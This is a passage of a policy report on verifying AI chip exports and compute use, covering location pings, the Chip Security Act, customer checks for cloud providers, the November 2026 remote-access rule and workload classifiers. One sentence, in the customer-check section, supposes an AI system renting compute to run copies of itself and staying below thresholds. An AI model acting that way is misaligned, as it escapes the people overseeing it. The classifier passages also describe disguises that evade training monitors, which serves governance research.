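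The result held in every scenario, so it doesn't depend on any single guess, such as the price of a visit. But a simulation covers only the situations its designers included, and no regulator has yet run a large ping system against real smugglers. Overall, CSET expects location verification to produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a cost it calls "feasible but non-trivial". It also warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have had too little attention.

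That sounds more expensive than the IAPS estimate of under $1 million, but even $100 million would be 4% of the value of the servers sent to OBON, the Bangkok firm in one of the largest suspected smuggling cases. Whether a ping system is worthwhile probably depends less on the cost of running its servers than on how many diverted chips it would miss and how much staff time its false alarms would take up.

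CSET recommends that BIS start by letting companies use any method that meets the four criteria, then decide after a trial period whether to require a specific one. It also wants a single body to know where each chip should be, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. If each new owner had that duty instead, a smuggler who bought chips from a reseller would be responsible for reporting them missing.

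CSET prefers to have an independent operator, certified by BIS, run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip company that finds evidence of diversion may have to report one of its large customers, and may lose future sales as a result.

### What pings miss

The most obvious limit is accuracy. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that a ping can place a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a small delay makes the measurement inaccurate. Pings can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart.

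For many purposes this imprecision doesn't matter, because the regulator only needs to know which country a chip is in. It matters more near a border. For example, a ping might not show whether the H200 chips that ByteDance and Tencent have to keep in Hong Kong had crossed to the mainland, since the centre of Shenzhen is only about 30 km from the centre of Hong Kong.

A ping also works only when the chip is switched on and connected. Avellar points out that this leaves regulators with little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when a smuggler may find it easiest to redirect them. Pings wouldn't have settled the Megaspeed case quickly either, because Nvidia found many of the missing chips by searching more warehouses. US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking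 of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But these devices track the box they are in, and smugglers may take the chips out of it.

A chip that doesn't respond to a location check may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or in a data centre that its owner keeps offline for security. If BIS monitored a million chips and 1% stopped responding each month for innocent reasons, it would have to distinguish any smuggled chips from 10,000 innocent cases a month. Smugglers tend to move chips in bulk, so BIS could start with buyers whose chips stop responding by the thousand. It would still need people to visit the sites of buyers who couldn't give a good explanation.

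BIS is short of such people. Avellar describes its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and doubts that the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for 2027 would cover the whole shortfall. One remedy would be to accredit private auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. Avellar suggests checking first with pings, then sending inspectors or asking for a video tour if something looks wrong.

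Voltgrid News reports that a well-resourced adversary could also make a chip appear to be somewhere it is allowed to be. The speed of light limits how far away the responding device can be, but that limit applies to the chip only if the chip itself sent the reply. The method therefore depends on how well the chip protects its private key from an owner with physical access to the chip and plenty of time.

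These weaknesses would probably let the most capable smugglers through. They would be less useful to a small trading company that buys servers with a false address and ships them on, and many known cases are closer to that. Avellar argues that a check can be worthwhile even if smugglers can evade it, because evasion costs money and some people will give up. CSET agrees that the added cost could deter some smuggling but thinks nobody can know how much.

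### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make location verification a legal requirement. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the original bill required "chip security mechanisms" in advanced AI chips before export. It covered the chips and the computers built around them, which are listed under 3A090 and 4A090 on the US control list. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

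The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the bill in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The requirement applies "to the maximum extent practicable" and only to techniques already feasible when the law takes effect, which favours pings and inspections over new kinds of hardware. The requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it seems to leave out chips that are already abroad and stay where they are.

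The committee defines a mechanism broadly, to include software, firmware (the low-level code that runs a device), hardware and physical measures such as periodic on-site audits or inventories. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads this as letting Commerce decide which method to require, with any one being enough. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports the bill, says companies would choose. Who chooses matters because inventories failed CSET's test. If Commerce lets companies rely on them, the law could add paperwork without making diversion much easier to detect.

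Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, adds that "periodic" audits may be predictable, which would let owners prepare for them. Nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits for this reason. The wording allows Commerce to do the same but doesn't require it. Rehman also objects that the deadlines are too slow and longer than those in the May 2025 version, but they are maximum periods, so Commerce could act sooner.

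In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This gave the Act a much better chance of passing, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, gave his approval on December 3 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Faisal says the Act directs Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so inventories still seem to be an option.

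The House's final text of the defence bill includes the Act. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on December 9 that Congress was on course to pass the bill within days. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline and the president signs the bill in December 2026, Commerce will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

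### Industry objections and Nvidia's tool

The chip industry has mainly objected that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia said otherwise in private. According to Newsroom America's account of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), company representatives answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

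Nvidia's own product is better evidence than Foster's recollection. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses server data and signal travel times to assess whether chips are where they should be. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The company will require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it.

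This makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, but it doesn't show that they work against determined smugglers. The 100,000 chips are fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Customers who keep using a voluntary tool are also the least likely to be hiding something. The new requirement should reach some riskier buyers, but it doesn't cover companies that say they are buying chips for their own use.

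Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start, which chips it will cover or what will happen to companies that refuse, according to Voltgrid News. Nvidia reportedly supports the necessary attestation only on its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, which would leave out the H100 and H200. Researchers have demonstrated pings on the H100, so the older chips may be left out more because of what Nvidia has chosen to support than because of technical limits.

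Nvidia announced the requirement three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Huang acknowledged at the hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, Faisal reports. Senators also asked about Megaspeed. According to The Business Times, a federal indictment alleges that the company helped divert AI technology to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

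Other objections concern privacy and security. Owners may not want anyone to have a map of their data centres, and some critics fear that a tracking feature could become a back door into the chip. Nvidia has raised the same concern about remote "kill switches". The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that companies would hold the location data and tell the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It adds that on-site audits would let owners keep sensitive data centres offline.

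The reply on privacy is reasonable, but it adds to CSET's worry about conflicts of interest. The fewer people outside the company who see the data, the more BIS depends on the company to report its own customers. An independent operator could ease both problems by holding the data and passing on only suspicious cases, but owners would then have to trust that operator.

### Location is not use

A chip can be where its licence requires and still be used by someone the licence was meant to exclude. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server. An American firm might be using it for cloud services, or a middleman linked to China might have made it part of a cluster for training models. A ping would return the same location in both cases.

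The article also argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, but that claim looks weaker now that Nvidia is doing something close to it for 100,000 chips. Better technology still won't remove the problem of the Singapore server, so Avellar treats a chip's location, its user and its use as three separate things to verify, each with its own methods.

For a government deciding whether to share chips, location checks address only the risk that the buyer will pass them on. That risk is behind the licence requirement for Indonesia and four other countries. IAPS argues that more reliable checks could reduce the need for such country-wide restrictions. An Indonesian university that could regularly prove its chips were still in Jakarta would have a stronger case for a licence than one that could only promise to keep them there.

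BIS has already considered this kind of exchange. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes a special authorisation for data-centre operators who could verify that their chips hadn't left the destination country, and BIS named pings as one possible way to do this. The authorisation was part of the abandoned AI Diffusion Framework, so it was never tested in practice.

Such a deal would do nothing about misuse by the buyer. If the university trained a dangerous model on its chips, or rented them to a developer in another country, every ping would still come back from Jakarta on time.

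## Checking who rents compute

To learn who benefits from a rented chip, a government has to find out who the customer is, and the company renting out the chip is best placed to ask.

A compute provider can also limit or end a customer's access. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that a buyer can combine exported chips from several orders into one large cluster, while a customer who rents has only the computing power they are paying for at the moment. A government can therefore let almost anyone rent a little compute and restrict only the few customers who want a lot.

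### How a customer check works

US laws against money laundering require banks to identify their customers, find out who ultimately owns them, watch for suspicious activity and report it to the Treasury. Banks call this "know your customer", or KYC. Egan and Heim proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out AI compute. It has six steps:

1. The government sets a threshold in total FLOP. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount that developers used to train GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. Regulators would review the threshold regularly, because better training methods let developers do more with less compute.
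2. The provider adds up each customer's use. The type of chip and the hours billed show the most FLOP the customer could have performed. Warnings go off at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.
3. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider collects its registration documents, the names of its directors, and the identity of anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. The provider checks these against government registers and asks in general terms what the compute is for.
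4. The provider compares the answers with a high-risk profile written by the government. Warning signs include a place on a US sanctions list, money from an unclear source, directors with ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than the leading models needed.
5. The provider reports customers who fit the profile. It cuts off anyone whom the law forbids it to serve, or who reaches the threshold without completing the checks.
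6. The provider keeps records and watches for changes, such as a sudden increase in orders.

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, calculate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed. If 10^26 FLOP were the threshold, that customer would trigger the 50% warning on day 30 and the 80% warning on day 48, leaving 12 days to finish the checks. But the provider would know about the customer long before then, because the run would have cost at least $350 million at 2023 prices and the customer would have had to negotiate for a cluster of that size in advance. Heim and Egan expect most customers either to stay far below the threshold or to plan from the start to exceed it.

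The provider doesn't have to read customers' code or data. That protects trade secrets, but it also makes it hard to catch a false statement about the purpose of the work.

Egan and Heim also mention that an AI system might try to rent compute for itself, perhaps to run more copies of itself. Requiring every large account to belong to a legal entity with identifiable owners would make this harder. But one copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, so a system that rented little compute would stay below the threshold for a large account.

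### The unfinished customer-identification rule

The US government has tried to introduce a broader but lighter version of these checks. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers to launch attacks. President Biden's executive order on AI, in October 2023, also required providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The initial threshold was 10^26 FLOP. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to identify their customers too. Heim and Egan supported these measures but wanted the reports to cover models with other dangerous abilities.

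In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that combined the two orders. It hadn't finished the rule when Biden left office a year later, and Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back. That removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order stayed in force, but it deals with cloud accounts in general and doesn't mention AI.

*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes customer checks as a safeguard that is still missing, although the Trump and Biden administrations have both proposed them. It gives the example of Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud service. The case became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

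### Why renting was not an export

Renting a restricted chip was generally legal, even for a customer who couldn't have bought one. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by an American law firm, traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that export rules didn't apply to a company that provided computing capacity through the cloud. BIS confirmed this view in 2014. Export rules cover hardware, software and technical knowledge, and a customer who sends data to a distant computer and gets back an answer receives none of these from the provider. BIS similarly reasoned that a foreign user could run a program on an American server without an export taking place, provided the user couldn't download the program or obtain its code.

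In 2009 this opinion didn't weaken any controls on AI chips, because there were none. But after the October 2022 controls, a Chinese company that couldn't import a cluster of H100s could rent one in Malaysia.

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed a narrow fix in which BIS would require American providers to get a licence before supplying compute above the threshold to companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Some members of Congress wanted to go further. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to control the use of chips over a network, much as it controls their shipment. The House passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

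BIS then issued a rule under powers it already had. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip controls. Unusually, it says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) and said that China had exploited such loopholes for years.

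### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre abroad that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This requirement comes from the same rule that has required licences for chips sent to Indonesia and four other countries since November 19, 2026. The rule controls the chips that a data centre rents out, rather than declaring that renting is an export. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

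According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP. TPP measures the speed of the chips a customer can use, while Egan and Heim's threshold measures the total work those chips have done. A speed limit is easier to apply because the provider can check it when signing the contract, without keeping a running total. But a customer just below the limit can keep computing for years.

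The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Data centres count as linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as if they were one facility. This stops a provider from avoiding the rule by splitting a cluster between two neighbouring buildings. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies with several sites consider whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

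A customer counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, the same test that BIS uses for chip sales. The rule also covers indirect access, so a Singaporean company with no Chinese owners can't rent a large cluster and pass the computing power on to a company in Shenzhen. Chip exporters and data centres have to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

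A seller needs the licence only if, at the time of the sale, it has "knowledge" of how the data centre will use the chips. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A seller that investigates properly but is deceived is therefore in a much better legal position than one that never asks.

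The duty continues after the sale. Suppose a Thai data centre imports chips for local customers and a year later starts renting 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company. The data centre's owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand. Chips also remain controlled after a foreign manufacturer builds them into its own servers.

Data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough, so a slow decision by BIS could interrupt a service that was legal when it began. Data centres that continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but weaker for one that is content to use its current chips until they wear out.

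The legality of earlier arrangements is also disputed. Morrison Foerster describe some of BIS's statements about it as "contestable", and operators who relied on the 2009 opinion will presumably contest them. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia has told customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on a social network or products in an online shop, because it doesn't consider them a comparable threat to national security. These systems are an ordinary and very large use of AI chips. But the same chips can also train or run a language model, so the provider needs a way to confirm that a customer is really running a recommender system.

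### What 758 H100s can do

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the limit is equal to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s

In training, each H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, meaning 40% of that peak, the whole cluster performs:

758 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP per second

A training run at the limit would use about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. At the same speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 10.6 years. The 48,000 chips that Heim and Egan discuss could finish that run in 60 days, but they are 63 times the limit.

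| Training run | Approximate size | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Less than 10^23 FLOP | Less than 4 days |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s | 5 months |
| A model like GPT-4 | 10^25 FLOP or somewhat more | At least a year |
| A model at the 10^26 threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10.6 years |

A Chinese developer therefore can't use one data centre below the limit to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in any useful time. It can still do a lot of research, adapt existing models, and train a new one as large as DeepSeek V3, which was close to the best American models in 2024. The limit also doesn't prevent the training of specialised models that are dangerous despite being small.

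It would be difficult for the developer to train a model by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connections between distant data centres are much slower than those inside one building. Researchers are developing training methods that need less communication, but if the developer used them to combine the ten sites, the sites might then count as linked data centres under the rule.

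The limit is much less effective for inference, because each user's request can go to a different machine. A company could run a separate copy of its model in each of the ten data centres and send each request to whichever was free. BIS might argue that this links the sites, since balancing workloads is part of the definition, but each provider would see only its own 700 chips.

A single data centre below the limit can support a substantial service. DeepSeek reported that in early 2025 its entire public service, including its app and website, ran on an average of about 1,800 H800 chips. The limit allows more than two-fifths of that number at one data centre. More efficient models would let the same chips serve more people.

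Small rentals can also help a developer train models at home. Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that Chinese companies might send many small computing jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. They recommended that the Commerce Department collect figures every six months from American cloud companies on how much compute customers in each region were renting. An unexplained rise in small Chinese orders would be an early warning, although the figures would miss rentals from foreign providers.

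Generous limits also help with sharing AI. The countries under a US arms embargo include some of the poorest in the world, such as Haiti, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A university or start-up there is very unlikely to need 758 H100s, so foreign data centres could still rent it a useful amount of compute under this rule. Other sanctions may still restrict such rentals.

### Cost, hidden owners and rival providers

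Banks' experience suggests that customer checks could be expensive. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that financial companies in the United States and Canada spent $56.7 billion on compliance with rules against financial crime in 2022. But they argue that banks have to check every customer, while a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would affect fewer than a dozen developers, all of whom could easily afford the cost.

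That reply is weaker for the November rule. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed, 758 H100s cost about $2.8 million a month, which many more companies can pay. A provider also can't tell whether it is near the limit until it knows which of its customers have Chinese parents. Checking this is routine for Microsoft or Amazon, but a new data-centre company in Thailand may have no compliance staff. Even a small company, though, would normally investigate a customer before signing a contract worth millions of dollars.

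The history of banking also shows that companies may ignore such duties if nobody enforces them. Egan and Heim recount that American banks reported few large transactions between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did little to make them comply. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large sums into smaller ones, a trick known as structuring.

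A compute customer could do the same by opening accounts with several providers. To catch this, the providers would have to compare their customer lists, but competition law may stop them from sharing commercial information. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing any others. This method would work only if the customer used the same name with each provider. US competition authorities have said that companies may share information about cyberattacks, so a similar exception for compute seems possible.

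Customers can use shell companies to hide who is really renting compute. Egan and Heim propose requiring customers to name their real owners and senior staff, and having officials investigate some customers directly, which is practical while there are few large ones. They also expected help from a US requirement, due to start in January 2024, that companies report their owners to the Treasury. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A Chinese developer that sets up an American shell company no longer has to tell the Treasury who owns it, so the compute provider has less to check the company's answers against. Hidden ownership is probably the most serious weakness of customer checks, because every later step depends on identifying the customer correctly.

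The other major objection is that customers will go elsewhere. Heim and Egan argued in 2023 that broad restrictions would cost American cloud companies business, encourage China to build its own chips and leave the US government knowing less about what Chinese developers were doing. They opposed restrictions on whole countries and preferred to target companies on the Entity List, but BIS has chosen the broader approach. Heim and Egan's advice depended on their judgement that the models of 2023 had not yet shown serious risks to national security, and they wanted the government to tighten the rules quickly if later models did. Someone who thinks models have now shown such risks could accept their reasoning and still support the November rule.

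The rule is also harder to avoid by changing providers, because the licence requirement depends on the chip rather than the provider. A Chinese customer that leaves Amazon for a Malaysian company faces the same limit if that company uses Nvidia's hardware. The main legal alternative abroad is a data centre with Chinese chips, which are still scarce. In the longer term, Egan and Heim want other governments to adopt the same checks. Their model is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them.

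The rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover a chip that an American seller supplies to a data centre in Virginia. A Chinese company that rents time on that chip therefore appears to remain under the 2009 opinion, and Wiley Rein note that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position without completely reversing it. If so, the rule may lead some Chinese customers to use data centres in the United States instead. The US government could cut them off more easily there than anywhere else, but it would first have to identify them.

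## Checking what shared compute is used for

A customer can pass every identity check and then use rented chips to train a model that the provider's government would want to examine first. The provider usually can't read the customer's code or data, so it has to infer what the chips are doing from what it can observe without seeing either.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, interviewed six commercial compute providers and read the privacy policies of others to find out what they already record about customers' use of compute. Billing records show the number and type of chips and the hours used. They are hard for the customer to falsify because they come from the provider's own systems. Providers also track power use and traffic between servers so they can keep the machines working properly. Some record how busy each chip's processors and memory are.

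A provider can use these records to estimate how much computing a customer has done, which the researchers call compute accounting. It can also try to identify the type of work, such as training or inference, which they call workload classification.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) gives a simple formula for compute accounting:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

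Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. Each chip can perform up to about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster could perform at most 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Training runs reach 20% to 60% of that maximum, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for earlier steps to finish. Training with 8-bit numbers doubles the maximum.

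| Utilisation | FLOP in 60 days, 16-bit | FLOP in 60 days, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| 60% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 100% (never reached in practice) | 5.2 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

The provider can conclude that this customer may well have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, but almost certainly not one with 10^26. It can conclude this without knowing anything about the model. If a customer mixes number formats, JRC advises assuming the smallest one, which overstates the total.

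The estimate is an upper limit for any single model, because the customer may have trained twenty small models, abandoned several experiments or spent half the time serving users. JRC wouldn't count abandoned experiments towards the final model's total, so a customer may honestly report much less compute than the chip-hours suggest, and a dishonest customer could give the same explanation.

A second formula offers a cross-check:

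training compute = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes the token and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust the weight. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for training. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the AI Act cover both a hardware-based method and one based on the model's architecture.

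The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. If a customer declares a model that needed 10^24 FLOP and the chip-hours allow for 2 × 10^25, the provider can ask what happened to the other 95%. But many developers treat the size of their models and training data as trade secrets, so JRC recommends that regulators rely mainly on the hardware figures.

*Governing Through the Cloud* adds that providers should record how fast a customer computes as well as how much compute the customer uses in total. If a customer switched providers partway through a run to stay below a limit on total FLOP, the customer's speed would still look like that of a large run.

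### Telling training from inference

During inference, data passes forward through the network to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight contributed to the error and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The weights are then updated. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's power use dips briefly each time. In a large cluster, training also keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and makes them exchange results in regular patterns.

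Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran the largest recent test of whether software can spot these differences, reported in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran 1,404 computing jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the data-centre B200. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. A classifier that learned from these readings correctly identified whether a job was ML training in 98.2% of cases.

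Even with that accuracy, most alarms can be false when hidden training is rare. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the jobs that weren't training. If a provider screens 1,000 jobs that customers have declared as inference, and ten are really training, the classifier would probably catch all ten. But it would also flag about 30 inference jobs, so three out of four alarms would be false. *Governing Through the Cloud* warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if every alarm led to a report to the regulator. It proposed looking only at customers with enough chips for a frontier training run, comparing the result with what they declared, and investigating before reporting anyone.

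Customers may also disguise their work. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed 20 families of disguise and improved the classifier in response. They then tested it on each family after training it on all the others. The classifier still averaged 92.2%, but on the hardest disguise it detected only 43% of the training. That disguise mixed small training updates with ordinary inference, and the researchers had designed it knowing the classifier's weaknesses.

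A cloud company can trust these readings as long as its customers can't alter them. A government that has sent chips to a data centre abroad has less reason to trust them, because the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could replay old ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped an external probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data.

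The researchers then made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four disguises. They tested the classifier on each disguise without training it on that one. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of them. For the fourth, which again mixed small updates with inference, it caught between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the whole model, so a developer hiding a large run would need more chips or more time.

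Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a monitor that learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else, rather than learning to recognise training. This avoids having to guess how a cheat might disguise training. In a day of recordings from an H200, the monitor detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

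If each of 10,000 chips had a monitor with that false-alarm rate, an inspector would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The rate is unreliable, though, because it is based on a single false alarm. An inspector could also ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off thousands of monitors at once. A more serious weakness is that the inspector has to record the permitted work on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson mixed a little training into those recordings, the monitor later missed hidden training and gave no sign of a problem. An inspector would therefore have to control what the chips run during the recordings.

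These physical measurements come from a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights. Rahman and Tajdari tested servers with up to eight chips and detected at least 99.6% of the training that used several chips at once. This is encouraging, but those servers are far smaller than a cluster of 10,000 chips.

Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart. In the later stages of training, developers often have a model write many answers, grade them and then adjust the weights, which means much of the computation is inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules as models do more of their work after training.

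### Signed reports, re-runs and sealed programs

If a provider or government needs firmer evidence, it could have each chip report its own use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes a meter on the chip that counts clock cycles or some other measure of activity. The chip could sign the count with its private key, as it does in a location check. If nobody had tampered with the meter or the key, the signed count would prove how much work that chip had done, but not what the work was for. Chips already contain counters that engineers use to measure performance, but a regulator would need counters that the owner can't reset or bypass.

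A chip could also occasionally save a snapshot of its memory, including its share of the model's weights. To keep the weights secret, it could store only a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The hash would tie the chip to a particular model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that such logging is one to five years away.

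The snapshots become more useful when a developer has declared a training run and an inspector wants to know whether the declaration is true. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed repeating only samples of it, an idea that other researchers had developed to help people prove they had trained a model. *SciCheck* (2026), a recent design for checking scientific work, uses the same approach:

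1. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights, along with the training settings and the order of the data.
2. The developer publishes hashes of these files. It can't change the files afterwards without changing the hashes.
3. A random draw selects a few segments of the run. The random numbers don't exist until the hashes are public, so the developer can't know which segments to prepare.
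4. The inspector loads the weights from the start of each selected segment, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the weights the developer saved at the end.

The results never match exactly, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. *SciCheck* therefore compares the size of the mismatch with how far the weights moved during the segment. If the developer invented the segment or used different training data, the mismatch should be much larger than rounding would cause.

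If a share f of the segments is false and the inspector repeats k of them, the chance of picking at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a developer falsified 5% of the segments in a training run, an inspector who repeated 60 segments at random would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. In a run of 10,000 segments, this would take only 0.6% of the original compute. But if the developer falsified only 1% of the segments, the chance would fall to 45%. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi et al., 2023) suggests running tests that take less compute on every segment, such as looking for unusual jumps in the weights or in the model's error rate. The inspector can then repeat the suspicious segments as well as the random ones.

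Re-running a declared run can confirm almost everything about it, including the data and the model's design, but can't rule out that the developer secretly trained a second model. To check for that, the inspector would have to add up the compute in all the declared runs, compare the total with the chip-hours, and match the chips' snapshots to the declared models. The method is still a research proposal, and it requires developers to reveal their most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues assume that the inspector sees the full record and leave confidentiality to later work. Scher and Thiergart propose doing the checks in a data centre that both sides trust, which may be hard to find if they are rival governments.

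Attestation could protect those secrets better. Nvidia's H100 and recent data-centre processors from Intel and AMD can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's operator can't read. The chip signs a statement about which program ran, and the customer chooses what else to disclose. A customer could then prove that its model had passed a particular safety test, or that it hadn't trained on certain biological data, without showing anyone the model or the data. This works only if the chip is secure and the inspector knows what the program does.

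This is the most mature of the three techniques, since cloud companies already sell sealed computing to customers who want to keep their data private. But *Governing Through the Cloud* found in 2024 that nobody had fully tested it for checking compliance with AI rules, and that researchers had done less work on auditing training than on auditing finished models.

### Thresholds for closer scrutiny

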